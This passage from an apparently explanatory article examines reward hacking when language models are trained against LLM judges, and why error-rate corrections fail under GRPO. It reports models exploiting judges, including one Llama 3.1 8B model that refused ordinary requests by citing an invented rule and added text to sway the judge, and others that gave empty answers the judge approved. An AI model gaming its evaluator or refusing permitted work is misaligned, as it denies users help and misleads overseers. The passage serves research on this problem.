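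Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Models trained against them came to receive almost the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed this decline but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made a small judge agree with gpt-oss-120b more often, but models trained against that judge still learned to exploit it. A rubric can also add a fault, as the supportiveness rubric described earlier did by rewarding validation.

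Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. Models trained against them earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, but one, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, did so by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule, and adding text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. The researchers found this in all 100 of the answers they inspected. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Checking a trained model with a second judge is therefore a weak safeguard when the same tricks work on both judges.

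Ordinary tests of the judges did not show which one would be better to train against. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning had slightly higher agreement with gpt-oss-120b (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (0.86). But only training against the reasoning judge produced models that gpt-oss-120b scored highly.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which gives a J of 0.20, about the same as the lenient judge's, Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed. A model can learn to cause predictable errors, but not random ones. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a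 checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" was right 0.6% of the time, instead of 85.6%. In another experiment, training against a model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved.

### Why a corrected average doesn't repair rewards

The correction formula can't fix this, because it estimates how many approvals are wrong without identifying which ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, the lenient judge approves 480 of the good ones and 375 of the bad ones. The formula correctly estimates that 500 are good, but the 375 bad answers still get the same reward as the 480 good ones.

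A developer could apply the formula to each verdict separately. An approval would then be worth (1 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 1.19 and a rejection −3.57, which makes the average reward exactly 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, this changes nothing. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

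$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and these two steps undo it. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose instead acts on individual answers, but it needs a detector to identify which answers to penalize.

The judge's measured error rates also go out of date as the model changes. Suppose the model learns to give only one kind of worthless answer, which the judge always approves. The approval rate is now 100%, and the judge's TNR on these answers is zero. A developer who still uses the old TNR of 25% gets a corrected score of 119%, which the usual procedure cuts to 100%, even though the model is never right. Only a fresh set of human labels would reveal the mistake.
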